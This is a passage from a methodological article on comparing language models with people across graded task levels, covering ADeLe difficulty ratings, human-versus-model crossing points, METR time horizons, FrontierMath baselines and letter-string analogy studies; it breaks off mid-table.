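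If we take the rule literally, the typical person has an ability of around 1 on every scale. That is hard to believe for the knowledge scales, whose levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. More than 3 percent of people can surely answer an ordinary high-school question. Zhou and colleagues call the rule a rule of thumb and tested only models on the items. The levels therefore can't substitute for a human curve.

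### Who rates the items

Rating 16,108 items on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o make them. To check the ratings, five authors rated 900 items by hand, with three raters per item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote.

Their index of agreement is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they vary as much as random picks would. It averaged 0.83 among the human raters before discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the ratings the humans settled on. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. On a six-level scale, though, an index of 0.86 still means a typical difference of nearly one level between two ratings. Many of these errors cancel out over thousands of items, but they also mix items from neighbouring levels, which makes the curves flatter than they should be.

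GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its difficulty ratings might reflect its own weaknesses. The ratings predicted GPT-4o's results better than any other model's, but they predicted Llama 3.1 405B's almost as well, so any such advantage was probably small. A more ordinary weakness is that the human raters were all authors, and people who helped develop a rubric are likely to interpret it similarly.

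### Plotting one demand at a time

Most items make several demands at once. A chemistry question may need level 4 knowledge and level 5 logic, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of chemistry. Zhou and colleagues therefore count an item on a scale's curve only if the item has no higher level on any other scale. For example, they leave one medical question off the curve for identifying relevant information because it demands level 2 on that scale but level 5 on applied science.

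This rule left 3,785 items for Llama 3.1 405B and knowledge of natural science. The fitted curve passes 50 percent at level 4.3, which is the model's ability on that scale. The model should score above 50 percent on items at level 4 and below that at level 5.

The model got 62 percent of these items right. If the test contained 500 copies of each level 5 item, that average would drop below 40 percent, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the share correct at each level would not change. The mix of levels can also explain some disagreements about whether models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90 percent on an undemanding "reasoning" benchmark and below 15 percent on a demanding one.

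Requiring the plotted demand to dominate doesn't isolate it completely. As the plotted demand rises from level 2 to level 4, the limit on the other demands also rises from 2 to 4. Demands also tend to rise together in existing benchmarks. For example, the scale for abstraction and learning correlates above 0.8 with two of the others. Other demands may therefore cause part of the fall on any one curve, and Zhou and colleagues accept that the curves depend on how the demands correlate in their set of items. This makes an ADeLe curve weaker evidence about a single property than a series with matched items.

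Zhou and colleagues define ability as the area under the curve, which almost equals the level where the curve crosses 50 percent if the curve starts near 100 percent. For a model that crosses at level 3 with a slope of 2, the area is 3.001. But for a weak model that crosses at level 1 with a slope of only 0.3, the area is about 2.8. They also add an imaginary score of zero at level 20 and give it half the total weight. Some stronger models have abilities above 5, where no separate levels exist to check them, so these figures depend heavily on the imaginary score.

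### Atypicality, volume and unguessability

These three ratings cover features that change how hard an item is without changing the knowledge or reasoning it requires:

- **Atypicality** is how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared in textbooks, tests or on the internet.
- **Volume** rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need.
- **Unguessability** is the chance that a guess would be wrong. A question with four options scores 75.

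Of the 19 ratings, atypicality is the closest to novelty but the least well founded. GPT-4o has to judge from the item alone whether similar material was in training data that it can't inspect, and the human raters had no access to the data either. Their agreement with GPT-4o (0.83) shows that they have similar ideas of what looks unusual, but not that the items were unfamiliar to the models tested.

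Keeping the three ratings separate still helps explain why a model fails. If it fails an item with high volume but otherwise low demands, the likely cause is an accumulation of small errors. Averaging the ratings into one difficulty score would hide this.

### Predicting results on new tasks

If the levels capture what makes items hard for a model, they should predict whether it will succeed on items it hasn't attempted. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using the 19 ratings of each item. They gave the predictors three increasingly hard tests: new items from known tasks, new tasks, and new benchmarks.

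Each figure below is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| What the predictor uses | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The question's text, read by a specially trained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
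| Average word embeddings of the question | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| The other 16 ratings only | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |

The ratings predicted no better than the trained Llama on known tasks but did better on new ones, which is good evidence that they measure something general. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Atypicality, volume and unguessability predict a lot on their own, yet leaving them out makes predictions only slightly worse. The other ratings must contain the same information, so predictive success can't show which demand caused a failure.

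Prediction was weakest for reasoning models on new benchmarks. For o1, the figure fell from 0.853 on new items to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of hard items, since o1 solved 84 percent of the set and still did well at level 5. They propose a second rubric to divide items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Such a rubric is needed even more for the much stronger models of 2026. Microsoft also mentions gains from reasoning in GPT-5, but no ability profile seems to be available for the leading models of this autumn.

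Microsoft says predictions on new tasks were about 88 percent accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This looks like a misreading of the ranking figure, which isn't the percentage of predictions that are right. For GPT-4o, that figure was 0.882 on new items from known tasks and 0.852 on new tasks.

### Computing the crossing point

A crossing point requires a second curve, for people on the same items. Suppose the model has ability 3 and slope 2, as before, and the human reference group has ability 4 and slope 1. The two curves give these scores:

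| Level | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 26.9% |

Two logistic curves meet where their exponents are equal:

2(*x* − 3) = 1(*x* − 4), so *x* = 2

The model leads people by about 3 points at level 1, ties with them at level 2, where both get 88 percent right, and trails by 23 points at level 3. The crossing point is therefore level 2, although the model's ability is 3 and people's is 4. Reporting only the abilities would suggest that people are better at every level, while reporting only the crossing point would omit how quickly the model falls behind after it.

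In general, if the model has ability *b*₁ and slope *s*₁ and the people have *b*₂ and *s*₂, the curves cross at:

*x* = (*s*₁*b*₁ − *s*₂*b*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

If the slopes are equal, the denominator is zero and the curves never cross, so the group with the higher ability leads at every level. If the model's slope is gentler, the model is behind on levels easier than the crossing point and ahead on harder ones.

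A group's slope partly reflects how much its members differ, which is one reason the choice of people matters. Suppose half of them have ability 3 and half have ability 5, all with slope 2. Their average score would be 74, 50 and 26 percent at levels 3, 4 and 5, almost exactly as in the table. Half of these people have the same curve as the model and the other half do better, so the group's average is above the model's score at every level. The crossing at level 2 disappears because this group scores 94 percent there instead of 88, which shows that small differences on the easy levels can decide whether the curves cross.

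### From a point to a range

The four numbers in the formula are estimates, and dividing by the difference between the slopes magnifies their errors. If the model's true ability were 2.8 instead of 3, the crossing point would move from 2 to 1.6. If its slope were 1.2 instead of 2, the crossing point would be at level −2, so people would lead on the whole series.

One way to express the uncertainty in the crossing point is to list every level at which the gap between the two curves could plausibly be zero. With five levels, and 100 independent answers per level from the model and 100 from the people, the estimate of the model's ability is accurate to about ±0.14, but the 95 percent range for the crossing point is about 1.2 to 2.5. With 400 answers per level, that range narrows to about 1.7 to 2.2.

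The range is wider on the left because the curves lie close together there. The model's 3-point lead at level 1 is smaller than the margin of error with 100 answers from each group, so we couldn't be sure that the model leads anywhere. Its 23-point shortfall at level 3 is much larger than the margin of error. In this example, the data would support the claim that the model has fallen behind by level 3, but not that it does so at exactly level 2.

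These ranges assume that the logistic shape is right. Researchers can avoid some of the other assumptions by resampling. They draw new sets of items and people at random from the originals, refit both curves each time and record where they cross. Variants of one template should stay together in these draws because they aren't independent.

### False crossings at the ceiling and the floor

A *ceiling effect* occurs when items are so easy that nearly everyone gets them right. The remaining differences in scores are mostly due to slips, misreadings and faulty items. Suppose the people and the model both have slope 2, with abilities of 4 and 3, so people should lead at every level. But if people also make a careless slip on 5 percent of the items they could solve, they score 94.8 percent at level 1, where the model scores 98.2. At level 2 people lead, by 93.3 to 88.1. The slips alone make the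 curves cross at about level 1.6.

A *floor effect* is the same problem on items that almost nobody can solve. On questions with four options, a solver who always guesses gets about 25 percent right. If both groups guess, both curves flatten near 25 percent and chance will make them cross repeatedly.

The distortion is worse if only one group guesses. If the model in the table always guesses when it doesn't know the answer, while people leave a blank, the model scores 25 percent at level 6 and people score 12 percent. The model then seems to overtake people just beyond level 5, even though it can solve almost nothing there. Its guesses also move the real crossing from level 2 to about level 2.35.

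Open-ended answers remove most of the guessing. With other formats, both groups need the same instructions about leaving answers blank, and the fitted curve needs a floor above 0 percent to allow for lucky guesses and a ceiling below 100 percent to allow for slips. A simple safeguard is to accept a crossing only if the model is still clearly behind at the next level and neither group scores near 0 or 100 percent there. If both groups still score near 100 percent at the last level, the series has no measurable crossing point, and extending the curves past the data would be a guess.

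### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses the same kind of curve but orders its tasks, many of them in software, by how long they take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight.

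*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR published a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction would bring 320 minutes down to 256.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is a ceiling effect, correctly reported as a lower bound. METR also said its June figures are not robust, and it doesn't seem to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

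How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to its novelty. Entering a thousand invoices takes days but requires no new idea, while a five-minute puzzle in an invented alphabet may require one. ADeLe's volume scale is the one most similar to METR's scale. A model's time horizon could double because the model got better at keeping track of long jobs, even if it did not improve on unfamiliar ones.

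The time horizon also has no crossing point, because there is no human success curve for the model's curve to cross. Human completion times set the order of the tasks. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. It doesn't follow that people would succeed more often on those tasks, or that the model first falls behind people at that task length.

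## How people and models are compared

Even on the same items, the human curve and the point where it crosses the model's can change with who takes the test, how researchers combine the scores and what help everyone gets. Any of these choices can move the human level by more than the gap between people and models that researchers want to measure.

### Whose level is the human level?

Suppose a model gets 70 percent of the items right at one level of a series. Five people from each of four groups then answer the same items, with these invented scores (in percent):

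| Group | Individual scores | Average | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-olds | 30, 40, 45, 55, 75 | 49 | 45 | 75 |
| Crowd workers | 10, 50, 75, 80, 85 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| University students | 55, 65, 65, 80, 95 | 72 | 65 | 95 |
| Experts | 80, 85, 90, 95, 95 | 89 | 90 | 95 |

The model is ahead in four of the twelve comparisons and behind in eight. One of the crowd workers, who are paid to do small online jobs, scored 10 percent and may have clicked through without reading. That score lowers the group's average to below the model's, although the median worker still scored higher than the model. Among the students, two high scores raise the average above the model's.

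The right group of people to compare with a model depends on the claim. Experts are the obvious choice for testing whether a model could do a specialist's work, while children can show how much a task depends on schooling. In a series that grades novelty, the higher levels should also be less familiar to the people tested than the lower ones. Someone who uses modular arithmetic every day might find the eight-phase glim almost as familiar as the seven-day week.

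The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics of AI have scrutinized the machine's score but paid little attention to how researchers select and score the people. He calls one resulting bias "anthropofabulation", judging a nonhuman against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

The human sample is often very small. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. People averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1. The English tasks had two annotators each and those in other languages had one, all of them men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language technology. The human level of 95.0 percent on Arabic sentiment is therefore one man's score, and a confidence interval based on the number of items cannot show how another Arabic speaker would do.

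A low human score may also mean that the task is faulty. When the annotators sorted scientific papers into groups, they scored 49.2 and agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that a "superhuman" score on such a task may reflect a model's skill at reproducing arbitrary labels.

### One team or all of them

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI measured human performance on FrontierMath, its set of 300 difficult mathematics questions. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about forty strong students and specialists formed eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions and could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

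The average team solved 19 percent of the questions, and 35 percent were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22 percent, so whether it exceeded the human level depends on which of these figures is used. The model solved five questions, each team solved between about three and six, and all the teams together solved eight. The model's lead over the average team was less than one question.

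Neither human figure is quite fair. Counting a question as solved if any team solved it gives people eight attempts and the model one. The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects.

If the questions had been equally hard and the teams' results independent, the eight teams between them would have solved about 81 percent of the questions (1 − 0.81⁸). They actually solved 35 percent, which means that they mostly solved the same ones. A ninth team of similar people would probably have solved few new ones.

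The competition also had a larger share of the hardest questions than the full benchmark. Reweighting the results to correct for this raised the human figures to about 30 and 52 percent. The same correction predicted 37 percent for o4-mini, which had scored 19 percent on the full benchmark, so Epoch AI doubts that the correction works. Giving people and models the same items is much safer than adjusting the scores afterwards.

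### Matching the conditions

In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, a reader has to match "are" with "keys" despite the two nouns in between.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe Lampinen's 2023 re-examination of this result. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given the test sentences with no introduction to the task. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. They also handled deeper nesting than the human study had included, but without human scores at those depths, this can't show a lead over people. Today's models are much stronger than those in either study,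 so the case is now mainly useful as a warning about method.

Researchers should match these conditions where they can and report them where they can't:

| Condition | What to match or report |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The exact wording each group received |
| Examples | How many, and from which level |
| Practice | How many items each solver tried before scoring began |
| Feedback | Whether solvers learned that an answer was wrong, and what else they learned |
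| Time | Minutes for people; tokens, hours or money for models |
| Pay | The fee, and any bonus for correct answers |
| Tools | Paper, calculators, web search, code |
| Attempts | How many, and whether the first or the best one counts |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who compare models with people to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's.

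Testing everyone under the same conditions doesn't always help them equally. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models feedback as they worked on puzzles. With one style of prompt, GPT-5-Thinking did best when the feedback included suggestions, solving 68 percent of the puzzles. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, its score fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini did no better with any type of feedback than when they could just save their progress and try again.

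Time limits may affect how people and models compare. The MIT teams had under 12 minutes per question on average, though members could divide up the work, and o4-mini took between 5 and 20 minutes. Although these times are similar, Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite question. Testing both groups at two or three time limits would show whether the limit affects which group does better.

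Pay affects how hard people try, and it has no counterpart for a model. The competition paid $1,000 to the winning team and $150 to participants who won no prize. A crowd worker on a flat fee earns the same for a careless answer as for a careful one, which tends to lower the measured human level.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to compare minds that can't take the same test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows their distinction between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall, and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

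Firestone recommends three ways of removing such obstacles, with examples from image recognition:

- **Limit the machine as people are limited.** Tiny changes to a picture of a cat, invisible to people, can make a program call it a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first, the changes needed to fool the program also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
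- **Limit people as the machine is limited.** Programs confidently labelled meaningless patterns as objects such as crossword puzzles, but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from such a list agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each.** Rewards in psychology experiments differ between rats, children and adults, because offering dollars to a rat would not test how it learns from rewards.

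Researchers could apply the second method to ConceptARC by giving some people the code numbers that the models saw.

Some differences between people and models remain even when the test is fair. In 2018, Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People and networks had the same answer options, and people did better, so blurred vision couldn't explain the result. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone accepts this as a real difference, but only for networks of that design, and he mentions another design that could solve such problems by brute force. Current models differ too much from these networks for the result to apply to them.

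Millière and Rathkopf name two biases that favour people. *Auxiliary oversight* means taking a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something incidental to the ability may have caused it. They describe three such causes:

- **Extra demands.** A model may give a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", yet do worse when asked which is better English. The question requires it to make an explicit judgement about grammar as well as to track grammar.
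- **Too little computation.** One experimental model could process a sentence for more or fewer internal steps before answering. It had to complete a sentence about needing larger jars because something was "too big". With few steps it favoured "jars", and with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".
- **Interference.** A small network can learn a general method for a kind of addition while answers it memorised earlier still disrupt its output.

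A defender of a model could attribute almost any failure to an incidental cause. Millière and Rathkopf count a cause as incidental only if it lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. Checking this means examining the model's internal workings, which outside researchers usually can't do with the leading commercial models. They can instead remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the score rises.

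The second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a model's success because the model used a different method from people. They argue that a network with its own general procedure for adding numbers can add, even if people add differently. Researchers can start from human abilities, they say, without making resemblance to humans a condition of having an ability. This is their reply to the possible objection that human thought is the only sensible standard, since humans are the one undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. The reply seems right for a graded series, where people's results show which levels can be passed and how well, but people's methods have no special authority.

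### When help removes the novelty

A serious objection to these accommodations is that they may reduce the novelty the series is meant to grade. The worked examples that closed GPT-4's gap on base-8 addition may have brought out an ability the model already had, or they may have made base 8 familiar. If they made it familiar, the higher score belongs to an easier level of the series. Firestone makes a related point when he remarks that programming human behaviour into a machine would be less interesting than removing a superficial difference.

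Practice makes a task less novel for people too, and they bring decades of experience that isn't counted as help. Withholding examples only from the model, as in the 2022 grammar study, therefore doesn't keep the task equally novel for both.

The most important distinction is between help that explains what the task is and help that explains how to do it. Before the glim questions, a solver could see this example: "Today is Monday. Which day will it be in 2 days? Wednesday." It shows the form of the question and answer without revealing anything about glims. A solved glim question would teach part of what the level tests.

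A good design would give people and the model the standard examples from the lowest level. It would then test separate groups of people, and fresh runs of the model, with 0, 1, 4 and 16 examples from the level being tested. If the gap between them disappears after one example, the model had probably misunderstood the question. If people need one example and the model needs sixteen, the model can learn the new convention but does so less efficiently, and Chollet defines intelligence as this kind of efficiency.

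### Many runs are not many people

A hundred runs of a model are more like one person taking the test a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, than a hundred people each taking it once. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that all the runs share the same parameters and training, so treating them as separate participants makes the results look more certain than they are.

Suppose a level has 40 items and the model solves the same 24, or 60 percent, on every run. The margin for predicting its score on other items of this kind is ±15 points, however many runs there are, because every run after the first repeats the same result. Applying the usual formula for independent answers to the 4,000 answers from a hundred runs would wrongly give a margin of ±1.5 points.

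Most models' results vary between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard questions in each of two runs, and eight in total, so it solved only four questions both times. The runs used different software, which may explain some of the variation. These scores are now far out of date. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set in September 2026.

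*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing sample sizes on independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the total number of answers. It also warns that models' answers vary much less than people's. Researchers who used a model's variation to plan a human study would recruit far too few people.

Researchers should report different details for people and models. For people, they should give the number tested and the spread of individual scores. For a model, they should give the exact version, the settings, the number of runs, how many items went from right to wrong between runs, and how much the score changed when they reworded the prompt. A claim about language models in general requires testing several models, ideally from different developers, each counted once.

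### Comparing the falls

A lower score for the model at an unfamiliar level doesn't show that novelty hurts it more than people. It may have been behind already. In this invented example, all figures are percentages:

| | Familiar level | New level | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Model A | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Model B | 98 | 78 | 20 |

Model A trails people by 10 points at the new level, but it trailed by 10 at the familiar one too, so novelty cost it no more than it cost them. Model B is still ahead of people at the new level, yet it lost more. The quantity to test is the difference between the falls:

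extra cost of novelty = (model familiar − model new) − (people familiar − people new)

This gives 0 points for Model A and 5 for Model B. The calculation uses four measured scores instead of two, so detecting an effect of a given size takes about twice as many items per level.

Whether people or a model decline more can also depend on whether the decline is measured in percentage points or in odds, and neither scale is the correct one. Suppose people's success rate falls from 70 to 55 percent and a model's falls from 98 to 90 percent. People lose more points, 15 against 8. But the model's odds of success fall from 49:1 to 9:1, a factor of about 5.4, while people's odds fall by a factor of only about 1.9.

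Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing familiar items on which people and models score about the same, well below 100 percent. They can also look for a crossing, where a model scores clearly above people at the familiar level and clearly below them at the new one. The model's score has then fallen further than people's on any scale that preserves the order of scores. A crossing is therefore stronger evidence than unequal falls alone that the change of level lowers the model's performance more than people's, though novelty may not be the only thing that changed.

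The shape of a decline in accuracy can also mislead. Firestone describes a study in which people recognised objects from small patches of a photograph until the patches shrank to a critical size, then suddenly failed. Image-recognition networks declined gradually on the same patches, which suggested that they recognised objects in a fundamentally different way. But the researchers had selected the patches using human results. When Funke and colleagues selected patches using a network's results, the network's accuracy also fell suddenly. A task series whose levels are based on human difficulty may likewise produce a neater curve for people than for models.

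### Levels without a human reference

The items at the top of a series may have no human scores, because nobody has solved them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures of this kind, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

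Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A difference of two solved conjectures to none could easily be luck, but Astra kept solving the same two in further attempts with larger budgets and varied software. Across all attempts, it disproved one six times out of six and proved the other four times out of four. It also solved three more at least once, for a total of five. The team's 172 attempts at 56 of the others all failed.

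The 3 percent also depends heavily on the budget. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

A correct solution at this level can't be memorized, because no complete solution existed when the model's training ended. It may still contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous open problem may need only a small change to a known method. The set therefore avoids contamination but doesn't grade how novel a solution is.

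The set can't show where human and model scores cross either. People score zero because Bloom selected problems that people hadn't solved, so a model can only tie with them or beat them. Puzzles chosen because models fail them have the opposite bias. The matching human figure would be how often a mathematician solves one of these problems in 72 hours, which no one has measured.

Failures are also hard to interpret because a model might find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines were for an existing theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

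When there is no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why and to provide another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. Another option is to use problems that only their authors have solved. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, collected research problems whose contributors had short, unpublished proofs. In its second round, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems on seven of the ten problems. At least one person has solved each problem, but estimating a human success rate would require giving the problems to other mathematicians.

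## A worked case: letter-string puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets

If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become? Most people would say *ijl*, because they read the change as "move the last letter on by one". Someone could also answer *ijd*, taking the rule to be "replace the last letter with *d*". Douglas Hofstadter introduced these letter-string puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy in a setting that requires almost no knowledge. The puzzles have no single correct answer, but the studies below count answers like *ijl* as correct.

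Researchers have graded the puzzles in two ways, the first being how unfamiliar the alphabet is. Suppose the prompt gives an alphabet with *b* and *u* swapped, so that it starts *a, u, c, d* and later runs *s, t, b, v*. If *cde* becomes *cdf*, then *rst* becomes *rsb*. A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer *rsu*.

The other grading is by the number of *generalizations*. With none, the second string differs from the first only in its letters. Each generalization adds another kind of difference. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, the second string might use numbers (1234 becomes 1235) or double every letter (*iijjkkll* becomes *iijjkkmm*). It might also be longer, run backwards, skip letters or have an *x* after each letter. A puzzle with three generalizations could use *llxkkxjjxiix*, which combines doubling, reversal and the added *x*.

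This second grading comes close to grading by required understanding, since each level adds a relation the solver must grasp. But it also makes the puzzles more ambiguous. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *lkji* could reasonably become *mkji*, which advances the highest letter by one, or *lkjh*, which moves the last letter one step further in the string's descending order.

### GPT-3's lead and the first shuffled alphabet

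In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports that the students' scores varied widely, but GPT-3 beat their average on most types of problem. Webb's team concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without being trained to.

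Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that the puzzles appear on many web pages. ChatGPT supplied some when they asked it for an example. They therefore shuffled the whole alphabet, so that it began *x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n*, and increased the step from one letter to two. In the ordinary alphabet, a two-letter step would change *abcd* to *abcf*.

GPT-3 scored below 10 percent on four of the six types of these problems. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which require only letters already in the string. The 121 students at the University of Washington who took the same test did about as well as they had on the ordinary puzzles. Webb had predicted that the changes would make the puzzles much harder for people too. In a later study by Webb and colleagues, people found steps of two harder than steps of one in the shuffled alphabet, so human performance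 on these problems varies more than the first result suggested.

Hodel and West checked whether GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet by giving it the same puzzles with steps of one. They used a lenient standard, requiring only that it keep at least 30 percent of its original score, which it did on every puzzle type but one. Because the check used the puzzle itself instead of an easier question about the alphabet, a low score could mean either that GPT-3 hadn't grasped the new order or that it couldn't reason with it.

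### More letters out of place

Lewis and Mitchell turned the shuffled alphabet into a graded series by moving 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters. They used seven different alphabets at each level above zero, and added a last level in which symbols replaced the letters. They recruited 263 people online to solve 14 puzzles each. The table gives percentage scores averaged over all the alphabets.

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's shortfall |
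|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 | 6.5 |

On puzzles with no generalizations, people did about equally well in every alphabet, but the models' scores dropped in unfamiliar alphabets, most of all on symbols, which widened the gap between people and models. The gap narrowed as the number of generalizations increased. With three generalizations, neither people's nor models' scores changed much between alphabets, because both were already low.

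People may still have an advantage when a puzzle demands more understanding, even if the measured gap disappears. Some of the "wrong" answers at the harder levels may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous puzzle, and scores near the floor leave little room for a gap.

The averages also mix the alphabets in different proportions for people and GPT-4. On puzzles with one generalization, symbol puzzles accounted for about 28 percent of people's answers but only about 16 percent of GPT-4's. People found these puzzles much harder than the others, so their average is lower than it would have been with GPT-4's mix. The 8.7-point shortfall is therefore probably too small.

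This series has no crossing point, because people outscored all three models even in the ordinary alphabet. The apparent conflict with the 2023 result comes from the human scores, since GPT-3 scored about the same in both studies. On puzzles without generalizations, the online participants did better than the UCLA students had.

Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension more strictly than Hodel and West did. They gave each model an alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, even when that letter or the given one had moved. In those cases, it named the previous letter correctly 97 percent of the time. It made no mistakes with symbols. GPT-4 could evidently read the new order but often failed to use it in a puzzle.

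### Moving the blank

The 2023 study also introduced *digit matrices*, which are Raven's puzzles with digits instead of shapes. For example, if the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 \_, the answer is 6. The blank was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell made one variant with the blank in a random position and another with symbols instead of digits. They tested 301 people.

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
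|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Blank moved | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Symbols | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 scored 9.5 points higher than people on the original puzzles but 29.4 points lower once the blank had moved. Its score fell by 33.3 points while people's rose by 5.6, a difference of 38.9 points. Because the ranking reversed, this is better evidence than the letter-string results that a small change affected the model more than people. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was in all nine positions, so misunderstanding the layout doesn't explain the drop.

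A likely explanation is that these models learn to continue text, and filling a blank at the end is a continuation. Filling a blank in the middle also requires using the text that comes after it.

Symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4 here, although they had caused the largest drop on the letter-string puzzles. But symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out the puzzles in which digits rise or fall. The remaining puzzles could be solved by matching and combining symbols. Unfamiliar characters seem to have caused trouble only where the solver had to use a new order.

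De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the 2023 digit-matrix test with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and confirmed the original result. They used the same materials, so their replication doesn't show how the model performs when the blank is moved.

### Adults, children and GPT-4o

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, added a second human reference group. They tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024 on simple puzzles in three alphabets: Latin, Greek and an invented list of symbols. They intended Greek to test near transfer and the symbols to test far transfer. They used the same five puzzles in each alphabet. Each model took the test about as many times as there were people in a group, on variants made by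 shifting the letters along.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
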